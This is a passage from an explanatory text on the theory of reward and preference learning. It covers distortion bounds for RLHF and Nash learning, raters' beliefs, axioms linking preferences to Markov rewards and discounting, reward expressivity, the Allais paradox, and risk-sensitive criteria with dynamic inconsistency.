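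(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5, a user picks the better response 99.3 per cent of the time when the utilities are 1 and 0, and the bound is about 2.5. To see where the bound comes from, suppose one response has utility 1 for a fifth of the users and 0 for everyone else. All the other responses have utility 0 for that fifth and 0.1 for the rest. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, while the majority chooses it about 38 per cent of the time. Together they split almost exactly 50-50 on every pair, so the comparisons don't reveal which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.20, 2.5 times the others' 0.08.

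The bound falls towards 1, meaning no loss, as β approaches 0. Users with a small β make many mistakes, and when mistakes are common enough, their frequency varies almost linearly with the difference in utility. Users with a large β choose reliably, so their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the response that users prefer, and selects a policy that no rival beats more than half the time on average. Standard RLHF does worse, with a worst-case distortion at β = 5 that is above 2.5 and at most about 6.4 if training can move the model anywhere. If training must keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. A single set of scores cannot match every win rate when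 users disagree, so the fit is most accurate for the pairs that appear most often in the data. If the limit on training rules out the response that appears in most of those pairs, the model has to choose between responses whose scores poorly reflect their utilities.

These results also hold for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues show that DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their setting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that dropping the reward model doesn't help because DPO still has no theory of whose preferences count. The problem extends to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The top-ranked model could in principle be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

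Worst cases may be rare, and losses were much smaller in a test on real ratings. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.28. Their method, which can serve different groups different responses, reduced this to 1.08. The method requires the system to know which groups a user belongs to, though the groups may overlap. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot that knew students' family incomes could mention the grant only to those who need it.

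### Raters' beliefs about the agent

Even a single rater's comparisons may reflect expectations about how the trained agent will behave, as well as preferences. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff and another shows it taking a longer road inland. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly may choose the cliff road, while a rater with the same values who expects it to swerve may choose the inland road.

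The usual model for clips of behaviour puts the sum of rewards in each clip into the Bradley-Terry formula. The later regret model scores each action by how good it would be for an agent that acts optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal agent with the agent that the rater imagines. They argue that raters should ideally have in mind what the agent will be able to do after training, and they tested this in a simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes acted at random. When this noise affected half of the agent's moves, raters who expected that amount produced an average return of −7.4, while raters who expected noise on only a tenth of moves produced −10.9. But when noise affected a tenth of moves, raters who expected no noise produced a higher return (3.1) than raters who expected the right amount (1.5).

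They then checked whether people's beliefs influence their comparisons. Participants watched a simulated car drive well, watched it drift across lanes and crash, or saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and the other more cautious. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. This is modest evidence that a reward fitted to comparisons may encode a preference for slow driving when raters actually have a low opinion of the car.

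If so, the reward will become outdated as the car improves, even if the rater's values stay the same. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters samples of the agent's current behaviour between rounds of training. The samples must be representative, because a developer that hid the crashes could steer raters towards the answers it wanted.

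## From preferences over histories to a reward signal

Learning a reward function from someone's judgements or behaviour makes sense only if some reward function captures what that person wants. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, generalised this assumption to all goals. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives, its reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that if the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy proposed, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

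Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a policy that gives one action in each state, the hypothesis is trivially true, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) notes. A designer can give the agent a reward of 1 when its action matches the policy and −1 when it doesn't. But such a goal already specifies what to do in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

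Policies also combine badly. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with two possible goals: reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, or reaching the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best paths for the two goals might send the rat straight to the big cheese and past both small ones, whereas the best path for the combined goal collects all three.

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. The environment determines which histories are possible, and the agent has to find a policy that makes good ones likely.

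### Utilities for whole histories

Each step in a history is an observation followed by an action. If preferences among lotteries over finite histories satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the theorem gives every history h a utility u(h). A designer can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility that it causes:

Reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

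When we add these rewards up, the utilities of the intermediate histories cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty history. Maximising expected total reward is therefore the same as maximising expected utility, and the reward hypothesis holds for every goal that satisfies the four axioms.

Suppose a robot's owner wants it to inspect both a bridge and a park for potholes during a round trip. Inspecting one is worth 5 to her, and inspecting both is worth 10.

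| History | Utility | Reward on the way out | Reward on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, then park | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Park, then bridge | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Bridge both ways | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Park both ways | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Crossing the bridge on the way back earns 5 or 0, depending on how the robot went out. With a longer history, the reward could depend on something that happened a thousand steps earlier. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and the four axioms don't guarantee that one exists.

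### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·h for the history that starts with step t and continues with h, and t·A for the lottery that puts t in front of every history in A. The axiom uses a discount function γ(t), which gives each step a number from 0 to 1. For all lotteries A and B over histories and every step t, it requires

[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A

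These are the same uneven mixes that earlier expressed ratios of utility differences. In utilities, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step in front of two continuations therefore multiplies the gap between them by γ(t), whatever the continuations are.

The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if a utility function that represents it has the form

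u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is a Markov reward and the empty history has a utility of 0. It is easy to see why. If we let B be the empty history, then t·B is just the step t, and the equation for gaps becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t) × u(A). Calling u(t) the reward r(t) gives the formula. Conversely, if utilities have this form, r(t) cancels when we subtract u(t·B) from u(t·A), which leaves the gap the axiom requires.

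Suppose r(t) = 2 and γ(t) = 0.9, and the two continuations are worth 10 and 0. The longer histories are then worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2. The gap between them is 9, which is 0.9 times the original gap of 10. The expected utilities of the left and right mixes in the axiom are (11 + 0.9 × 0)/1.9 and (2 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9, which both equal 11/1.9, or about 5.79.

The preferences determine r up to multiplication by a positive number. The designer can't add a constant to r, because the empty history fixes the zero point. This agrees with the earlier finding that adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best.

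The discount function also determines the kind of problem the agent faces. If γ(t) is 1 at every step, rewards add up undiscounted, and if it is a constant below 1, the sum is the usual discounted return. A step with γ(t) = 0 can end an episode, because nothing after it affects the utility.

### From histories to policies

The axioms so far concern histories, but an agent has to choose a policy. Bowling and colleagues assume that policy π₁ is at least as good as policy π₂ if and only if, from some step N onwards, the lottery over histories that π₁ produces is at least as good as the one π₂ produces. So a policy that has a robot spend its first hour charging can still be the better one, as long as it eventually overtakes the alternative and stays ahead.

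Some pairs of policies may remain unranked, even though the agent can compare any two lotteries over histories. Suppose one policy always earns 0, while the total reward from another alternates forever between 1 and −1. Neither policy's total ever reaches a point after which it stays at least as high as the other's, so the two policies are unranked. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only one way of handling infinite sequences.

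They also distinguish between an agent that pursues its own goals and one that pursues a designer's. For example, a robot's owner may see the recipient unwrap a parcel when the robot does not. The same theorem applies to the owner's preferences, but the histories are sequences of her observations, and she has to send the robot a reward that it cannot compute itself.

### What discounting assumes

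The fifth axiom shows that choosing a discount factor constrains which preferences an agent can have. Suppose an owner prefers one parcel today to two tomorrow, but two parcels in 31 days to one in 30. No discount function fits her preferences, because adding the same 30 uneventful days to the start of both histories can shrink the difference in their value but can't reverse which one is preferred.

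The economist Tjalling Koopmans derived discounted utility from axioms in 1960. Pitis (2019) writes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that Koopmans and most of his successors considered only outcomes that are certain. Pitis also cites a 2002 review of research on human behaviour, which concluded that the discounted model "has little empirical support". This evidence about how people choose doesn't settle what a designer should want from a machine.

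Pitis extends the argument to uncertain outcomes by considering prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. He assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the earlier history, and adds three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

- The agent is indifferent between two policies that produce exactly the same behaviour from its current state.
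- It ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way just before and just after taking the action, while it doesn't yet know the next state.
- Following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another approaches the utility of following it forever.

The second of these conditions, called dynamic consistency, does most of the work. The agent has one utility function for plans before the action and another for the same plans after it. Both represent the same preferences, so each has to be a positive affine transformation of the other:

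Utility before the action = R + Γ × expected utility after the action

The constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount factor. The derivation allows both to depend on the state and the action, so Γ need not be the same everywhere.

Pitis shows what can go wrong with a fixed discount factor, using an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the high path 50. Suppose the best plan from the middle path has a utility of 80 and the best plan from the high path has a utility of 70, and that waiting one step before starting either plan lowers its utility by 10.

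With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward per step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path. Walking forever then has a return of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, although the high path should be better by 50. With these utilities, any other fixed factor below 1 also puts the high path 10 below the middle one. Factors of 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high path, with rewards of 0 and 25, give the correct utilities of 0 and 50.

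Pitis proves that for any fixed discount factor below 1, there is a reward function whose optimal policy and optimal values match the agent's true preferences. However, that reward function may rank other policies wrongly. This matters because a trained agent may never reach the optimal policy, so the reward function also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

A discount factor also depends on how long a step lasts. If a designer halves the length of each step, a factor of 0.9 has to become about 0.949 to discount the future at the same rate. Small errors in the factor can have large effects. Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of receiving the same reward at every step forever by over 10 per cent, from 100 to 111 times that reward.

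Pitis allows the factor to exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less. Earlier economists had argued that it should not exceed 1, because repeating a step with a factor above 1 would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that many such repetitions are impossible. For example, a chess player doesn't need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

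### From memorylessness to a plain sum

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain a similar result by adding one axiom, memorylessness, to the usual four. It requires the agent to rank any two lotteries over continuations the same way whatever happened before the current state. They prove that each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything after it. Bowling and colleagues' axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number.

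Stronger axioms give simpler utilities. In the table, m is Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's multiplier, and φ assigns a number to each state, like the potentials in reward shaping.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | Any number for each history |
| Memorylessness | u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h) |
| Temporal γ-indifference, same γ for every step | u(t·h) = r(t) + γ × u(h) |
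| Additivity | u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | u(h) = φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is difficult to interpret, but it does imply that if each half of one history is better than the corresponding half of another, the whole history is better too. Memorylessness doesn't imply this. Suppose a good first half is worth 3 and multiplies the value of the second half by 0.5, while a poor first half is worth 2 and multiplies it by 1. A good second half is worth 10 and a poor one 8. The two good halves together are worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, while the two poor halves are worth 2 + 1 × 8 = 10.

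Path-obliviousness means only the starting and final states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

A plain sum of rewards can have the same effect as discounting. If the task has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each step, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much on average. A discount factor may therefore represent either impatience or a risk that the task will end early.

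### Planning backwards

A Markov reward makes it possible to plan one step at a time. Let the value of a state s under policy π be the expected return from s onwards, written V(s). Each history from s has a return of r + γ × (the return from the next state). If we average over all these histories, the average return from each next state s′ is V(s′), so

V(s) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

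where a is the action that π takes in s. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose 1957 work on MDPs arose from a problem about replacing equipment. To find the best policy, the planner picks the action that makes the right-hand side largest in each state:

V*(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

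Suppose the robot can leave the depot by the river road or through the park. The river road leads to a bridge that is open half the time and raised the other half. If the bridge is open, the robot can expect a return of 80 over the cobbles or 70 on the footpath. If it is raised, the robot can expect 40 by waiting or 30 by making a detour. The planner works backward from the end and uses the better option in each case, so the open bridge has a value of 80 and the raised bridge a value of 40. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for leaving the depot, the river road is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40) = 54. If the park leads to a state worth 55, the park route is worth 0.9 × 55 = 49.5, so the robot takes the river road.

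The planner never had to compare complete plans. With 20 places like this, each offering two options, there are over a million possible plans, but the planner needs only 20 comparisons once it knows the values of the states that follow.

Independence makes this shortcut valid, because it means that replacing one part of a mixture with something better improves the whole, whatever the other part is. The river road is a mixture of what happens if the bridge is open and what happens if it is raised, so the planner can choose between the cobbles and the footpath without knowing what the robot would do at a raised bridge or how often the bridge is open.

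The robot that loses points for risk of damage shows what can happen without independence. It preferred the slow route if the parcel was intact, but the fast route if there was an even chance that the parcel was already broken. Suppose it has to plan before it can inspect the parcel. Working backwards, it first considers the case where the parcel is intact, and chooses the slow route. By its own scoring, this plan is worth 16 at the depot, less than the 23 it would get from a plan to take the fast route.

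Memorylessness similarly makes the past irrelevant to which continuation is best. After history h, an agent's total utility is u(h) plus a positive multiplier times the utility of what follows. The agent can't change u(h) or the multiplier, so the best continuation is the same for every history that led to the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use this to prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Their proof assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and that every policy has a well-defined value.

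Independence is sufficient for backward planning, but so is a weaker condition. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, assumes only that when two plans begin with the same choice, one is at least as good as the other overall if its continuation is at least as good in every possible next state. This version of dynamic consistency allows an agent to evaluate risk at each step by something other than an average. The robot with the damage penalty violates even this condition.

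### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues ask whether a designer can always find a Markov reward for a goal stated in terms of behaviour. In one version of the problem, the designer divides the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the reward has to make all the acceptable policies optimal and all the others worse. They prove that for some combinations of an environment and a set of acceptable policies, no Markov reward does this. They prove the same for goals that rank policies or histories.

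Abel and Ho informally restate this result as if every finite environment had such an inexpressible set, which is too strong. In an environment with one state, for example, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable policies.

In the most instructive counterexample, an agent has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it takes opposite actions in the two states. The inspection robot's goal has this structure. Let a and b be the rewards for going out by the bridge and through the park, and let c and d be the corresponding rewards for coming back.

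| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Out by the bridge, back through the park | a + γd | Yes |
| Out through the park, back by the bridge | b + γc | Yes |
| Bridge both ways | a + γc | No |
| Park both ways | b + γd | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + γc + γd, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards or discount factor the designer chooses.

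Bowling and colleagues show that this goal breaks the fifth axiom. If the robot goes out by the bridge, the owner prefers it to come back through the park, and if it goes out through the park, she prefers it to come back by the bridge. The axiom allows an earlier step to shrink the gap between two continuations, but here it reverses their order. Her goal is still rational, since it satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, as the utilities of 10 and 5 show.

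A looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value, helps with some goals. Suppose the bridge is noisy and the robot may cross it at most once, so that only "bridge both ways" is unacceptable. No Markov reward can make the other three policies equal and better than this one, because by the same sums, making those three equal makes all four equal. But a reward of 1 for each trip through the park and 0 for each crossing of the bridge puts all three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one, though it also ranks "park both ways" first. Abel and colleagues therefore measure both this standard and the stricter one, which requires the acceptable policies to be equally good.

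Their other counterexample concerns a state that the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot always turns left at the depot, so it never enters the park, but its owner accepts only a policy that would also drive slowly there. A policy that turns left but would drive fast in the park produces the same histories, so every Markov reward gives the two policies the same return. This goal violates both Bowling and colleagues' assumption that preferences over policies follow from preferences over histories and Pitis's axiom about policies that produce the same behaviour.

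The unreached state is a less serious problem for the reward hypothesis, because the owner's preference doesn't affect anything that happens. She might still have a good reason for it, such as a worry that someone will push the robot into the park, but then the description of the environment should include a small chance of that. The two policies then produce different histories, and a penalty for speeding in the park distinguishes them.

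Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or establishes that none exists. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights given by how often the policy takes each action in each state, discounted over time. The requirements on the returns are therefore linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming can solve in a reasonable time. The algorithm compares acceptable policies only with policies that differ from one of them by a single action, so it doesn't have to check every policy.

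They used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible goals are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions, which has 81 deterministic policies. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express was below 100 per cent in nearly all settings and fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The share was higher when the acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value.

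These results show that inexpressible goals also occur outside specially constructed examples, but they don't show how often a designer would encounter one. A random set of policies may have nothing in common that anyone would want, and Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

A further experiment used a reward designed for two very cautious policies in a small grid with a goal square and a fire. The agent slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves, and under these policies, when it was next to the fire, it steered in a safe direction until a slip carried it forward. Over 50 runs, a Q-learning agent quickly learned one of the two policies from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. A Markov reward that expresses the task may therefore exist even when the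 obvious reward doesn't express it.

A reward can also fail when the environment changes. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal may be expressible by some reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Their algorithm can search for a reward that works in every environment on a given list, but the designer has to know which environments to include.

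### Adding memory to the state

The inspection robot's problem disappears if its state records which route it took on the way out. The customer's door then corresponds to two states, "came by the bridge" and "came through the park", so a reward of 5 for each place it hasn't yet inspected is a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues report that follow-up work by Abel and others resolved the opposite-actions counterexample in a similar way. Adding information to the state also works for another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which an agent may pick any direction on a grid but must then keep to it. No Markov reward expresses this task if the state records only the agent's position, but if it also records the direction of the last move, the designer can penalise every turn.

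In the extreme case, this remedy uses the entire history as the state. Every goal that satisfies the four axioms then has a Markov reward, which is the change in utility at each step. But the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, and an agent that never sees the same state twice can't learn from having been there before. The practical question is therefore how little of the past the state needs to contain.

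Suppose the robot has to inspect ten streets, and the owner doesn't care about the order. The robot could visit them in over 3.6 million orders, but it only needs to remember which streets it has visited, and there are 1,024 possible sets. Pitis describes a general method for simplifying histories like this. It merges two histories if they end in the same state and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after both. He warns that the result may still have infinitely many states, even if the original environment had only a few.

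Haskell develops this idea for problems with a fixed number of steps. A person's attitude to risk may depend on past wealth, and their enjoyment of consumption may depend on their habits. Researchers usually decide in advance what the state should record about these things, but Haskell derives it from the preferences. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both, and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. He proves that, under his axioms and some technical conditions, this gives the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation. If the available choices also depend only on this smaller state, a version of the Bellman equation gives the best policy.

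The method requires preferences that would be very hard to observe. The agent has to compare the same plan after different pasts, such as a traumatic one and an elating one, but nobody gets to choose between pasts. A designer who uses the method for a machine would have to supply these comparisons.

### Other ways to state a goal

A designer can also state a goal without using a discounted sum of Markov rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating a goal. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They compare rankings instead of optimal policies because training may not find the best policy, which is also why Pitis's cliff example matters.

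They prove that each of the following can express a goal that the other four can't:

- **Limit average reward** ranks policies by their average reward per step in the long run, so that no finite delay matters.
- **Linear temporal logic** states a condition on the whole history, such as "always return to the charger eventually", and ranks policies by the probability of meeting it.
- **Reward machines** add a small memory that changes with events and determines which rewards apply.
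- **Regularised reinforcement learning** adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, for example to encourage varied behaviour.
- **Outer nonlinear Markov rewards** apply a function to the expected return, so that a designer can ask for an expected return as close as possible to 50 instead of as high as possible.

Some of the 17 options can express everything that these five can. The most general lists the designer's ranking of all policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these expressive options is practical to optimise in general, and they conclude that no option is both highly expressive and easy to use with current techniques. Their comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state, so it doesn't show what agents with memory could achieve under each option.

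The choice also affects reward learning. Many reward models score each step, which assumes that a Markov reward can express what the raters want. If the raters prefer a robot that varies its route, more comparisons won't fix the model, because no function of a single step can represent that preference. Subramani and colleagues call for learning methods that can use other ways of stating goals. Risk-sensitive goals, absolute priorities and fixed constraints can cause similar problems, though some also conflict with the original four axioms.

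Abel and Ho suggest that researchers have chosen Markov rewards largely because they make computation easy. A planner can combine them one step at a time with the Bellman equation, whereas average reward, for example, is harder to compute. Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from rewards, as reinforcement learning usually has, or from preferences. Starting from preferences makes the agent's goal clearer, but someone then has to describe those preferences in a form short enough to write down and simple enough to optimise.

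## Risk and unknown probabilities: where independence strains

The independence axiom lets a planner work backwards, but it is also the axiom that people most famously violate in their choices. The French economist Maurice Allais published the standard counterexample in 1953.

### The Allais choices

Allais asked his readers to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. The table gives the probability of each prize, in francs.

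| | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose A and D. With utilities for the three prizes, preferring A to B means

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring D to C means

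0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100)

The two results contradict each other, so no utilities fit these choices, however risk-averse the person is.

Leonard Savage showed where independence comes in by spreading the probabilities over 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
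| A | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | Nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | 100 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | 500 million | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference between A and B, or between C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

How often people break this rule depends heavily on the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and judged the paradox fragile. One of the strongest results they list is from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, in which 59 per cent of 75 people chose the equivalents of A and D, and nobody made the opposite mistake of choosing the equivalents of B and C. In John Conlisk's 1989 version, with prizes in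 millions of imaginary dollars, the figures were 44 and 7 per cent of 236 people. But in a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller with small prizes, only 5 per cent of participants violated expected utility in either direction when the money was imaginary, and 8 per cent when it was real.

The pattern is most likely when the prizes are large and imaginary and the middle prize is close to the top one. It is less common when experimenters describe the options as compound lotteries. It tends to reverse when the risky option moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst prizes. In Allais's version, the risky option moves 10 percentage points to the best prize and only 1 to the worst.

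Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) tested two explanations together. One is probability weighting, in which people treat a small chance as larger than it is. The other is that people compare the options' payoffs with each other, so they judge the same lottery differently depending on the alternative. Both played a part, and the researchers classed 38 per cent of their subjects as choosing mainly through probability weighting.

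### A mistake, or a reasonable concern with the whole lottery

When Allais questioned Savage over lunch in 1952, Savage gave answers that violated his own theory. He later decided that he had made an error, which he would have avoided with the ticket table. The effect is weaker with compound lotteries, which fits this reading because they display the common part of the two options much as the table does. However, a change of answer shows only that presentation matters, because the table may either help people see what the options have in common or distract them from the fact that A is certain.

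Allais thought that a reasonable person could choose A and D. In B, only ticket 1 pays nothing, so without it the chooser would be certain of a fortune. In D, 89 other tickets also pay nothing, so one more hardly matters. On this view, the importance of a 1 per cent chance depends on the rest of the lottery, so it is a mistake to value the parts separately, as independence requires.

A defender of expected utility can answer that the outcomes are described too coarsely. Winning nothing may be worse when it comes with regret at having turned down a certain 100 million. If the utilities are 1.2 for 500 million, 1 for 100 million, 0 for nothing and −2 for nothing with regret, then A beats B by 1 to 0.99 and D beats C by 0.12 to 0.11. But someone who is allowed to split outcomes after seeing the choices can explain almost any choices, and independence then rules out very little.

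*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) also describes an account by the philosopher Isaac Levi that keeps independence and gives up completeness. In Levi's account, the chooser has no settled preference between some of the options, and picking one of them doesn't reveal a preference.

The designer of a robot must still decide whether its caution about one risk should depend on the other risks it faces at the same time.

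### Caution that expected utility allows, and caution that it forbids

An agent can be cautious without violating independence. If its caution comes from a concave utility function of the return, such as the square root, it still ranks lotteries by expected utility and so satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

Three other ways of building in caution break independence:

- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** at level τ is the average return over the worst τ of cases, for example the worst 10 per cent.
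- **A variance penalty** scores a policy by its mean return minus λ times the variance of the return, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- **Probability weighting** averages the returns with weights that differ from their probabilities and usually depend on how each return ranks among the others.

CVaR is an extreme form of probability weighting because it gives no weight to outcomes outside the worst cases. At the 10 per cent level, Allais's option A scores 100 million. The worst tenth of B consists of a 1 per cent chance of nothing and a 9 per cent chance of 100 million, so B scores 90 million. C and D both score 0. An agent that follows CVaR therefore strictly prefers A to B but is indifferent between C and D, which violates independence.

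### A best policy that needs memory

Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show how a variance penalty affects sequential choice. An agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, which it cannot influence, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose both values of the first reward are equally likely and there is no discounting.

| Policy for the second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score | Score if λ = 4 |
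|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 − λ/4 | 0.5 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 − λ/4 | −0.5 |
| Take the same as before | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ | −3 |
| Take the opposite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Always taking 1 is best when 1.5 − λ/4 is above 1, so when λ is below 2. If λ is above 2, the best policy is to take the opposite of whatever came first. Choosing at random between policies doesn't help, because the variance of a mixture is at least the average of the policies' variances.

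To take the opposite, the agent has to remember the first reward. As with the inspection robot, no Markov reward can make this the only optimal behaviour unless the state records what came first. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their fifth axiom.

The policy also makes the agent turn down a guaranteed extra point after a first reward of 1, even though taking it would mean giving nothing up. An agent whose utility increases with total reward would never do this, however risk-averse it was. Variance counts unusually good results as risk, just as it does unusually bad ones. CVaR doesn't have this defect, because improving a result never lowers CVaR.

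### Agents that abandon their own plans

Suppose λ is 4, the agent plans to take the opposite of the first reward, and that reward turns out to be 1. If the agent now applies its rule afresh, taking another 1 guarantees a total of 2, which scores 2 because it has no variance. Sticking to the plan scores 1, so the agent takes another 1. By the same reasoning, it takes 1 after a first reward of 0. It therefore always takes 1, a policy it scored at 0.5 at the start, lower than the score of 1 it gave the plan it dropped.

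This is dynamic inconsistency, which also affects the quantile criterion. The agent can foresee its change of plan, so before the first reward arrives, it would gain by giving up 0.4 of certain reward for a device that held it to its original plan.

An agent that maximises the expected utility of the total avoids this problem, because independence lets it choose what to do after a first reward of 0 separately from what to do after a 1. An agent with a variance penalty can't separate these choices, because whether a total of 2 after a first reward of 1 is desirable depends on what the agent would have got after a 0. Once the agent knows the first reward was 1, that other outcome is no longer possible.

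The simplest remedy is to commit to a policy, which is easier for machines than for people. A designer can compute the whole policy in advance and never let the robot replan, as in the method for optimising quantiles described earlier. But a robot that can't replan can't react to anything its model left out, such as a new road closure.

Some philosophers reply that a rational agent doesn't need to be forced to follow its plan. An agent that practices what Edward McClennen called resolute choice carries out its plan because it adopted the plan, even though it is free to do otherwise. Such an agent gets the score of 1 that its more flexible rival misses. Critics object that by the time of the second choice, the agent is comparing a guaranteed 2 with a guaranteed 1. The uncertainty that the plan guarded against is over, so refusing the extra point no longer protects the agent from anything.

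A third remedy is to change the criterion to a nested risk measure. The agent works backwards, applying the measure at each step to the values of the next states, so it never has a reason to revise its plan. But it may be far more cautious than the designer intended. Suppose a robot makes two deliveries, each of which earns 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. Over the worst tenth of cases, its average total is 0.9, since both deliveries fail only once in a hundred times. Nested CVaR at the same level gives 0, because it averages over only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, which amounts to assuming that both deliveries fail.

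Nesting also needs a measure that never falls when a result improves. CVaR satisfies this condition, but the variance penalty doesn't, so nesting would leave the agent in the example as inconsistent as before.

### Which criteria allow exact backward planning

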